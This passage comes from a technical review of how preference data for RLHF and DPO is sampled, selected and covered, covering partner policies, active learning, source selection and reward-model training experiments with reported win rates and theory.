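In the three-response example with a separate feature for each response, the design samples A, B and C equally often. About 440 of every 1,000 pairs then compare C with another response, up from 20 under the reference policy. If the reward is instead a multiple of a single feature, with values 0, 1 and 2 for A, B and C, the design samples A and C half the time each and never samples B, because the two extremes give the most information about the multiple.

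This efficiency depends on knowing the right features. In the length example, where C is too long and B is the best response, comparing only A with C gives θ = −0.5, and the reward model ranks B below A. The half of the data that comes from the current policy partly reduces this risk, since it can still contain B.

The design also requires developers to know the features in advance, solve step 1 for every prompt, produce whichever responses the design selects, and choose how often each prompt appears. An ordinary language model has far too many possible responses to search, and its features change during training. Kim and colleagues note that standard convex optimisation can solve each design problem approximately, but they leave open how to avoid solving one for every prompt. They prove the design's advantage over purely on-policy sampling for linear features, but their language-model experiments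 concern on-policy DPO and reward distillation.

### Partner policies, optimism and tilted samplers

Developers can also compute an informative source anew in each round. In the method of Xiong and colleagues, a *main policy* writes one response in each pair and a *partner policy* writes the other. The main policy, π1, is the ordinary KL-regularised solution for the current reward estimate. If the existing data already cover the target policy well relative to the reference policy, the reference can serve as the partner, as in greedy sampling. Otherwise, the partner is the policy π2 that maximises

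U(π2, π1), subject to β·KL(π2‖π1) ≤ U(π2, π1).

U measures the uncertainty in the reward difference between the two policies, given the feature differences in earlier pairs. The constraint lets the partner move away from the main policy only as far as the information justifies. In the three-response example, with few comparisons involving C, the partner would write C more often than the main policy does.

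For rewards linear in d features, Xiong and colleagues prove that at least one main policy comes within ε of the best objective after on the order of d²/(s²ε²) comparisons, collected over roughly d rounds, ignoring logarithmic factors. Here s is the smallest slope of the logistic curve over the possible reward differences. They assume nothing about how well the starting data cover the target. Developers still have to use a validation set to identify the good policy.

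The uncertainty U has no exact formula for a neural network, so the partner is hard to compute. Xiong and colleagues therefore use approximations that make the two policies different, but not too different. They cite Anthropic's work on Claude, where the two responses came from versions of the model at different stages of training.

Optimistic methods put the exploration into the main policy itself. XPO, or exploratory preference optimisation, adds a bonus to the online DPO objective that favours responses the labels have not yet ruled out. Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?*, restate its guarantee. Over T rounds, the total loss is at most on the order of

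R·exp(2R)·√(C∞·T),

ignoring logarithmic factors, where rewards lie between 0 and R. The *coverability* C∞ is the largest density ratio of any candidate policy to the single distribution that covers all of them best. It is at most 3 in the three-response example, however rarely the reference policy writes C. For long responses, it can be enormous unless the KL penalty restricts the candidates. Kim and colleagues object that exploratory methods of this kind optimise complex and often impractical objectives, and that they do not explain the large gains from plain on-policy sampling.

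Shi, Zhou and Du proposed a simpler sampler for online DPO in 2024. As Li and Khashabi describe it, the two responses come from distributions proportional to

π^(3/2)·π0^(−1/2) and π^(1/2)·π0^(1/2),

where π is the current policy. If π is the exact solution for some reward estimate, these are the policies that result from multiplying the estimate by 1.5 and by 0.5. One response therefore comes from a policy that has moved further than π, and the other from a policy that has moved less. With the target policy as π in the three-response example, about 590 pairs per 1,000 compare C with another response, compared with 380 when π writes both.

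According to *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), the theory behind this sampler concerns how the source of the data affects DPO's convergence rate. To use the sampler, developers need token probabilities from both models, and combining them token by token only approximates the formula for a whole response. In Li and Khashabi's tests on UltraFeedback, the sampler reached 27.8% with Llama 3.1 and 17.3% with Tulu 3. Both results are higher than DPO's on the starting model's responses but lower than the equal mixture's.

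### Choosing which pairs to label

Active learning leaves the source alone and selects among responses already generated. The usual aim is to find pairs on which plausible reward models disagree. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, choose the pair with the largest *information gain*:

H(average prediction) − average of H(each model's prediction),

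where H is the entropy of a predicted preference, in bits. If two equally plausible models give the left response a 90% and a 10% chance of winning, the average is 50% and the gain is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. If both models predict 50%, the gain is zero. Every model expects a toss-up in that case, so a label would not help to tell them apart.

Computing this requires many plausible reward models, and the usual approach is to train several networks separately. Zhou and Biyik instead track uncertainty in a small subspace of one network's parameters and update it after each new comparison. Their method needed less computation than other Bayesian methods and learned as well or better from the same number of comparisons. They tested it on simulated control tasks rather than language models.

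Reported gains in data efficiency for language models vary widely. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models under Data Scarcity* (2026), BAL-PM, which combines disagreement among reward models with a preference for varied prompts, reduces the number of labels by 33% to 68%. The survey also reports that ADPO, which collects a label only when the estimated reward difference is too uncertain, matches DPO with about half the labels. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) uses information gain to choose responses and projects a potential 1,000-fold gain in data efficiency over offline RLHF, but this figure doesn't separate the effect of active selection from that of online learning.

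In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of selection in online DPO by comparing a random and an active method with the same prompts, starting model, training budget and number of labels. The random method picked pairs at random from the current policy's responses. The active method first chose the prompts on which the policy's responses had the highest entropy, and then the pairs with the largest difference in implicit reward. Oh and colleagues tested four models of up to 7 billion parameters on harmlessness, helpfulness and general instructions, with several reward models and language models as judges.

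Active selection did not consistently improve win rate over random selection, and each cycle of selection and training took about 20 times as long. Its clearest benefit was stability in a weak model. When Gemma 2B was trained for harmlessness with one of the judges, random selection changed average benchmark accuracy by −9.6 ± 15.9 points because some runs collapsed, while active selection changed it by 0.1 ± 0.4 points. The difference between the methods was much smaller for stronger models.

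This is evidence against one selection rule, not against active learning in general. A large difference in implicit reward means that the policy strongly favours one response, not that the estimate is uncertain, so a rule based on information gain would often choose different pairs. Oh and colleagues suggest another explanation, that the current policy's responses may already be so relevant that random pairs of them are nearly as informative as selected ones. This would apply to any selection rule. Selection also can't find a response that isn't among the candidates.

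Two newer methods try to overcome these limits. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) combines active selection with a mixture of sources. It generates candidates with a pool of different language models, estimates a lower and an upper bound on each response's reward, and uses these bounds to choose two responses to compare. *AERO* (2026) divides prompts between an expensive annotator and a group of reward models. For the annotator, it picks the first response by Thompson sampling, which draws one plausible reward model at random and takes the response that this model rates highest. The reward models label the pairs on which they are most confident. The method also discards pairs for which the reward models predict a nearly even preference. The reward models' labels have the same weakness as other pseudo-labels.

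### Choosing among source policies by coverage

Developers often have several candidate sources, such as policies trained for related tasks or against imperfect reward models. They would like to sample from the one that best covers the target policy, but they can't measure that coverage without knowing the target. Huang and colleagues show that the KL-regularised objective can serve as a guide:

E_π*[π*/π] ≤ 1 + κ·(J(π*) − J(π))/β, with κ of order exp(2R/β).

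The left side is the average density ratio under the target policy. Because the density ratio between any two candidate policies is bounded here, a policy with a high objective value must cover the target reasonably well. Without a KL penalty, two policies could earn almost the same reward and have no responses in common.

The inequality is useful for ranking sources, but it is too loose to measure coverage. In the three-response example with β = 0.5, the intermediate policy has a loss of 0.064, which gives a bound of about 380 on its average density ratio. The true value is 1.5.

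Their algorithm devotes some rounds to ordinary online learning and the rest to the source with the highest estimated objective. It estimates the objectives of the fixed sources optimistically, so that it tries each of them enough. It also considers a policy trained on all the comparisons so far, and estimates that policy's objective pessimistically. With W sources, the best of which has a loss of Δ, the total loss over T rounds is of order W·√T while T is below W²/Δ². Once T is large enough, the total loss is of order √T and doesn't depend on coverability. These rates omit logarithmic factors and factors that depend on R, which can be large.

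The full algorithm solves several difficult optimisation problems in each round, so Huang and colleagues also propose a version that needs less computation. It samples from whichever candidate source has the highest estimated win rate against the current policy. The current policy is also a candidate, so the method returns to on-policy sampling once no other source can beat it. Estimating the win rates requires some comparisons with sources that turn out to be poor. The theory is also weaker, because a source with a high win rate may still have poor coverage, although a low win rate can reveal the problem.

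In a test of this version, a model with 80 million parameters learned to summarise news articles using a simulated human reward. The four sources were two measures of similarity to expert summaries and two larger language models. After three rounds, the resulting policy won 54.0 ± 1.2% of comparisons against one trained by ordinary repeated DPO. It won 50.6 ± 0.3% against a policy trained only with the best source, which developers would not know in advance. By the third round, the method had switched back to the current policy's own responses.

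### When mixing or adaptation helps

The best-tested condition under which outside responses help is a weak starting policy. In the experiments of Sun and colleagues, Zephyr, Phi-2 and two other weak models all did better in the first round with outside responses than with their own. A weak policy's two responses may both be poor, in which case a label only identifies the less bad one. Outside responses must be good enough to make up for being off-policy, which is why the benefit disappeared for Llama 3.

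Experiments also support using outside responses in early rounds, but mainly for weak policies. Zephyr benefited from starting with the dataset and then switching to its own responses, and the win-rate method of Huang and colleagues made a similar switch automatically. Llama 3 reached 44.5% with its own responses throughout, but 40.6% when it started with the dataset. Developers therefore have more reason to switch when the policy's responses surpass the outside ones than after a fixed number of rounds.

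The usual argument for active selection is that labels are scarce, but tests disagree on whether it saves them. The savings reported for BAL-PM and ADPO suggest that selection can replace many labels, while Oh and colleagues found no consistent gain from selection with the same number of labels. In practice, the choice may depend on cost. With an automatic annotator, labeling more random pairs may be cheaper than adding a selection step that makes each cycle 20 times as long. The extra computation is easier to justify when experts spend minutes on each comparison, provided that selection does save labels.

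The case for mixing sources when a policy has lost diversity rests mostly on argument. If a policy gives the same response to a prompt 99% of the time, only about 20 of 1,000 on-policy pairs contain two different responses. If one response in each pair instead comes from a reference policy that gives that same response half the time, about 500 do. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) cites earlier findings that relying too heavily on on-policy data can destabilise DPO. These findings fit the argument but do not isolate lost diversity as the cause. The Gemma 2B results are also only indirect evidence, because they are for benchmark accuracy rather than variety. Raising the temperature is not an equivalent remedy, since the more varied responses in Li and Khashabi's experiment were also worse.

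## Whether better coverage produces a better policy

Mixing sources, collecting new batches and restarting the policy each change several things at once, so their gains do not show how much coverage contributes. A direct test changes only the source of the reward model's training responses and keeps the prompts, the labeller and the policy training the same. Three papers from 2025 and 2026 include such tests.

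### Who wrote the reward model's training responses

In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained reward models to guide Qwen3-8B-Base, an open 8-billion-parameter model, on medical questions. For each of 5,000 prompts, either Qwen3-8B-Base or Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much stronger model, wrote two responses, and GPT-4.1 chose the better one. Another reward model learned from both sets of comparisons. GPT-4.1 then compared the trained policies' answers to 1,000 new prompts with those of Qwen3-8B, a stronger model from the same family. The table also gives scores on HealthBench, which grades medical answers against expert-written criteria.

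| Who wrote the reward model's training responses | Win rate | HealthBench score |
|---|---|---|
| No reward model (starting policy) | 10.8% | 0.172 |
| The policy | 26.8% | 0.304 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 22.4% | 0.280 |
| Both | 30.7% | 0.303 |

Training on Gemini's better responses produced a worse reward model, even though fine-tuning the policy to imitate those responses raised its win rate to 25.8%. Poor coverage would explain this, because comparing two excellent answers provides little information about the mistakes of a weaker policy. But two Gemini responses are probably also closer in quality than two responses from the base model, so GPT-4.1's choice between them may depend more on style or chance. The experiment can't separate the effect of poor coverage from that of less informative labels. It also has no error bars. With 1,000 test prompts, the sampling error on a difference between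 two win rates is about two points, not counting variation between training runs.

The mixed reward model had twice as many comparisons as either of the others. It raised the win rate by 3.9 points over the policy's own responses but left the HealthBench score unchanged. Zhang and colleagues conclude that training on Gemini's responses led the reward model to learn superficial features that a language-model judge favours. GPT-4.1 was both labeller and judge, so extra labels of any kind might have had this effect by helping the reward model predict GPT-4.1's preferences more accurately. A run with twice as many comparisons of the policy's own responses would test this.

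The same paper found a better use for strong responses from other models. GPT-4.1 compared pairs of these responses and turned the differences into grading criteria for each prompt. A smaller model then checked the policy's answers against the criteria. With four pairs from a varied group of strong models, the policy reached a win rate of 34.4% and a HealthBench score of 0.351. Off-policy responses can therefore help if developers extract something from them that applies equally to the policy's responses. But this approach uses much more supervision than one preference label per pair, because a capable model writes the criteria and another model grades every sample.

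In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025), Razin, Wang and colleagues varied the share of on-policy pairs in the training data while keeping the number of labels fixed. Each prompt had one comparison, either between two responses from the starting policy, a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, or between two responses from the public UltraFeedback dataset. A gold reward model labelled every pair. The researchers measured each reward model's accuracy on both kinds of response. They also put all the reward models on the same scale and measured *reward variance*, the variance of a model's scores across the starting policy's responses to a prompt.

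| Share of on-policy pairs | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on the dataset's responses | Reward variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 66.0% | 63.0% | 0.630 |
| 75% | 65.6% | 73.2% | 0.616 |
| 50% | 64.0% | 75.8% | 0.555 |
| 25% | 61.6% | 75.4% | 0.438 |
| 0% | 58.7% | 76.2% | 0.314 |

Accuracy rises and falls with coverage, but not by equal amounts. Replacing a quarter of the on-policy pairs with dataset pairs lowered accuracy on the policy's responses by 0.4 points and raised it on the dataset's responses by ten points. This favours mixing sources when developers don't know exactly which responses the policy will write later.

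The differences carried over to policy training. After one pass through the prompts, the learned reward had risen most with the reward model trained entirely on the policy's responses, and it rose less as their share fell. The gold reward followed this order only roughly. Razin and colleagues found that reward models with high accuracy on the dataset but low accuracy on the policy's responses guided training poorly and tended to cause overoptimisation. This is the cleanest of the three tests because the prompts, labeller and number of labels were held constant. The two sources of responses still differ in quality as well as in distance from the policy, and the on-policy responses were not refreshed as the policy changed.

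Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, tested a different kind of reward model: a judge, which is a language model that reasons about a response before scoring it. Their policy, a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters, wrote 16 solutions to each mathematics problem, and a 120-billion-parameter model marked them correct or incorrect. The researchers trained a 32-billion-parameter judge on a balanced set of 18,774 of these solutions. They report that judges trained on other models' solutions did not reliably give the policy accurate rewards, and that training judges on the policy's own solutions led to better policies.

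Whether an answer to a competition problem is correct doesn't depend on a judge's taste, so gains in mathematics are easier to interpret than gains in win rates judged by GPT-4.1. The policy's average score on five mathematics competitions rose from 35.2% to 41.9% with the 32-billion-parameter judge before any special training, and to 43.4% after that judge had trained on the policy's solutions. Most of the improvement came from abilities the judge already had. The additional 1.5 points combine the effect of training the judge at all with the effect of using the policy's own solutions to train it.

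### The argument that on-policy sampling adds nothing

Policies trained online, on their own responses, usually do better than policies trained offline. In 2024, Tang, Guo and colleagues tested several possible explanations for this gap, including better data coverage. They rejected these explanations and concluded that on-policy samples are valuable in themselves.

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) argues that this conclusion lacks a mechanism. The labels on the fresh samples come from a model fitted to the same human comparisons that the offline method uses. Processing those comparisons cannot add information about people's preferences, according to the data-processing inequality from information theory.

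They also prove that the two methods should produce equally good policies under idealised conditions. In the simplest version, β is 1, and a bonus for the policy's *entropy*, or randomness, replaces the KL penalty. Suppose that the reward model can express exactly the functions of the form r = log π, where π is any policy that the policy network can represent. The proof then has three steps:

1. Offline training finds the policy π̂ whose log-probabilities, treated as rewards, best fit the comparisons.
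2. Reward-model training searches the same set of functions with the same loss, so it finds r̂ = log π̂.
3. The policy that maximises expected reward plus entropy is proportional to exp(r̂), which is π̂ again.

With an entropy bonus, training a reward model first gives the same result as training the policy directly. RLHF and DPO, which use a KL penalty instead, also give the same result as each other, provided that the policy network can represent the best-fitting policies among all possible ones. Kang's result that the two methods are equivalent in each round holds under similar conditions.

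The theorem holds for any dataset, however few comparisons it contains and however badly they cover the target policy. Coverage still matters. If only 20 comparisons in the three-response example involve response C, RLHF and DPO will make the same error about C. The theorem compares two ways of using the same dataset, whereas the tests of reward-model data compare different datasets.

For the same reason, it does not contradict Kim and colleagues' proof that on-policy learning can need far fewer comparisons. In their setting, the new labels in each round add information. Kim and colleagues' offline lower bound applies equally to both methods that Swamy and colleagues compare.

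Song and colleagues' separation between RLHF and DPO concerns a fixed dataset, but it assumes bounded rewards only for RLHF. The two methods therefore search different sets of functions, whereas the equivalence theorem assumes they search the same set. The theorem also does not determine which solution training finds when several fit equally well. Poor coverage makes such ties more likely because the comparisons then leave the rewards of some responses undetermined.

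### The gap between online and offline training

Real training does not match the theorem. Swamy and colleagues trained Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts, using the DPO loss for both the online and offline methods to rule out differences between optimisers. The online method sampled 25 summaries per prompt, ranked them with a reward model, and trained the policy to prefer the top one to the bottom one. The reward model started from the same checkpoint as the policy and learned from the same comparisons as offline DPO. A later version of *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* gives the following win rates against human-written summaries, with GPT-4o as judge and three seeds per method. In the last column, the starting policy generated all the labelled responses and GPT-4o supplied the labels.

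| Method | 1.4B model | 2.8B model | 1.4B model, labels only on the starting policy's responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 26.2% | 30.5% | not given |
| Offline DPO | 49.7% | 54.9% | 56.8% |
| Offline DPO, two passes | 52.2% | not given | not given |
| Online DPO from the starting policy | 56.1% | 60.8% | 58.8% |
| Online DPO from the offline DPO policy | 59.3% | 59.4% | 65.2% |

The last column is the most informative about coverage because no one had labelled the offline DPO policy's responses. The reward model still improved that policy by 8.4 points, so it must have generalised at least one step beyond its data. Labels on those responses might have helped more, but the experiment does not include them.

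Swamy and colleagues consider whether the gap arises because extra samples make optimisation easier. If so, adding prompts should also help, but nearly tripling their number raised the win rate by only about half a point. They accept that Song and colleagues' coverage argument explains part of the gap, but not all of it, because adding a KL penalty on fresh samples to DPO does not bring it level with fully online methods, and some methods with no reference policy do well. Their remaining argument, that both methods in their experiments use the same regulariser, is less convincing. The DPO loss restrains the policy only on the responses used in training, so the same formula gives more control when those responses come from the policy itself.

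Their preferred explanation is that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. Neural networks tend to need fewer examples to learn simple functions, so a reward model can find a simple rule that fits the comparisons. Reinforcement learning then only has to search the policies that are optimal for simple rules, whereas offline DPO searches all policies. Two results support this explanation. Separate reward models predicted held-out preferences better than DPO's implicit rewards did, and reward models much smaller than the policy were about as good at picking the best of several summaries as reward models of the policy's size.

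If this explanation is right, the gap should disappear when writing is no harder than judging. Swamy and colleagues tested two such tasks. For two-word summaries, online training raised the win rate only from 21.9% to 23.2%. In the other task, the reward was ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with a human summary that the models never see. Online training changed that score from 0.354 to 0.352.

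Both results fit the prediction, but coverage could also explain them. Two-word responses are much easier to cover than full summaries. With ROUGE-L, the reward model lacks the reference summary it would need to score responses accurately, and an inaccurate reward model can do little to improve a policy. The two explanations are compatible, because feature-based coverage is more likely to be good when a simple rule determines the reward.

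### Reward variance

Even a reward model that ranks every pair correctly can train a policy slowly. For the exact KL-regularised solution, lowering β changes the expected true reward on a given prompt at the rate

d E_π[r] / d(1/β) = Cov_π(r, r̂) = ρ·s(r)·s(r̂),

where ρ is the correlation between true and learned rewards across the current policy's responses, and s is the standard deviation across the same responses. If a reward model gives A, B and C scores of 0, 0.1 and 0.2 instead of 0, 1 and 2, its rankings are perfect, but the true reward initially rises a tenth as fast. A smaller β would compensate in this example. It would be harder to choose β if the reward model separated responses well on some prompts and hardly at all on others.

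Razin and colleagues prove a related result for policy-gradient training, the family of methods that includes PPO. If V is the reward variance under the starting policy, averaged over the training prompts, then raising the expected reward by a fixed amount takes time at least of order V^(−1/3). Dividing V by 1,000 therefore makes this lower bound ten times as large. The bound applies to the true reward as well as the learned one. It assumes exact gradients and very small steps.

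They also prove, for a simplified policy with a separate parameter for each response, that an accurate reward model does not guarantee fast improvement. A reward model that ranks every pair correctly can still take arbitrarily long to improve the policy, while one that gets nearly every ranking wrong can improve it quickly because it scores one good response much higher than the rest.

To test this, the researchers compressed the gold reward so that it kept every ranking but had a variance of 0.111. The compressed reward improved the policy more slowly than learned reward models with far lower accuracy. In the first few passes, a learned reward model also worked better than the original gold reward, whose variance was 0.256. But with longer training, the gold score levelled off sooner under a learned reward and sometimes fell.

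Across the five learned reward models and the compressed one, the increase in gold reward after one pass had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's responses, and 0.94 with a measure that averaged the two. The negative correlation is weak evidence about accuracy in general, because there were only six reward models and the researchers built one of them to combine perfect accuracy with low variance.

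Reward variance complicates the case for coverage but does not undermine it. A guarantee of small squared error also keeps the standard deviation of the learned scores close to that of the true rewards, so a reward model that compressed its scores into too narrow a range would not satisfy the guarantee. Ranking accuracy, the usual measure, can miss this compression. But good coverage does not help if the true reward barely separates the policy's responses. In the test with different shares of on-policy data, variance and accuracy on the policy's responses rose together, so the test does not show which of them produced the better policies.

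The gap Swamy and colleagues measured must have another cause. The later version of their paper points out that the DPO loss uses only which response won, so the size of the reward differences cannot affect the loss.

A reward model can also separate one policy's responses well and another's badly. Razin and colleagues trained several policies with four public reward models. The reward model with the largest variance produced the largest gains in its own score, but it was inaccurate, so it did not produce the largest gains in gold reward. The best reward model depended on the policy, so one that suits the starting policy may suit a later one less well. They measured variance only for starting policies, so their results do not show how quickly this happens.

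### Errors among the best responses

The coverage bounds treat an error on a poor response like an error of the same size on a good one. Zhang and colleagues show that errors among the best responses do more harm, because the exponential tilt moves the policy towards whatever the reward model ranks highest. They measure a response's true reward u by its rank among the starting policy's responses, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. A function f changes the order of the responses but not the overall distribution of scores. The trained policy's win rate against the starting policy is then

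∫₀¹ f⁻¹(u)·exp(u/β) du / (β·(exp(1/β) − 1)),

and its KL divergence is the same for every f.

With β = 0.1, a perfect reward model gives a win rate of 90%. A reward model that reverses the order of the bottom half of responses still gives 89.8%, but one that reverses the top half gives only 60%. Both faulty reward models get exactly a quarter of the starting policy's pairs wrong, so they would score the same on an accuracy test using those pairs.

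This suggests collecting comparisons of very good responses, which seems to conflict with the poor results from Gemini's responses. Those results were probably poor because Gemini's best responses are good in ways that the policy's are not. The reward model needs to correctly rank the best responses the policy itself can write. The formula also assumes that equally good responses always get equal scores, so it leaves out an important kind of error, such as overrating long answers in the length example.

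### Better reward models with similar policies

A reward model can improve on held-out comparisons without improving the policy. When Aggarwal and colleagues used the public reward model that led the RewardBench 2 benchmark, their policy's average mathematics score rose only from 35.2% to 36.0%.

Zhou and Biyik found a similar mismatch between reward-model accuracy and policy performance in simulated control tasks. With 60 comparisons per task, reward models fitted held-out preferences better when the pairs were chosen by information gain than when they were chosen at random. They then used each reward model to label a fixed dataset of recorded behaviour and trained policies on it with an offline reinforcement-learning algorithm. Across 12 tasks with five seeds each, the policies performed about equally well regardless of how the reward had been learned.

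Several features of this experiment could hide the value of a better reward model. Policies trained on learned rewards had little room to improve, because they already performed as well as policies trained on the true reward, or only slightly worse. The dataset also affects how much an offline algorithm uses the reward. If all the recorded behaviour is expert, the algorithm can largely ignore the reward and imitate that behaviour. Zhou and Biyik checked for this by also training policies with every reward set to zero. These policies performed worst on most tasks, so the reward usually mattered.

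Offline training also discourages the policy from moving far beyond the recorded behaviour, which limits how much it can exploit a reward model's errors. A language model trained with PPO keeps generating new responses, so the same errors could matter much more. The experiment is therefore good evidence that reward fit and policy quality can diverge, but weak evidence about coverage during RLHF.
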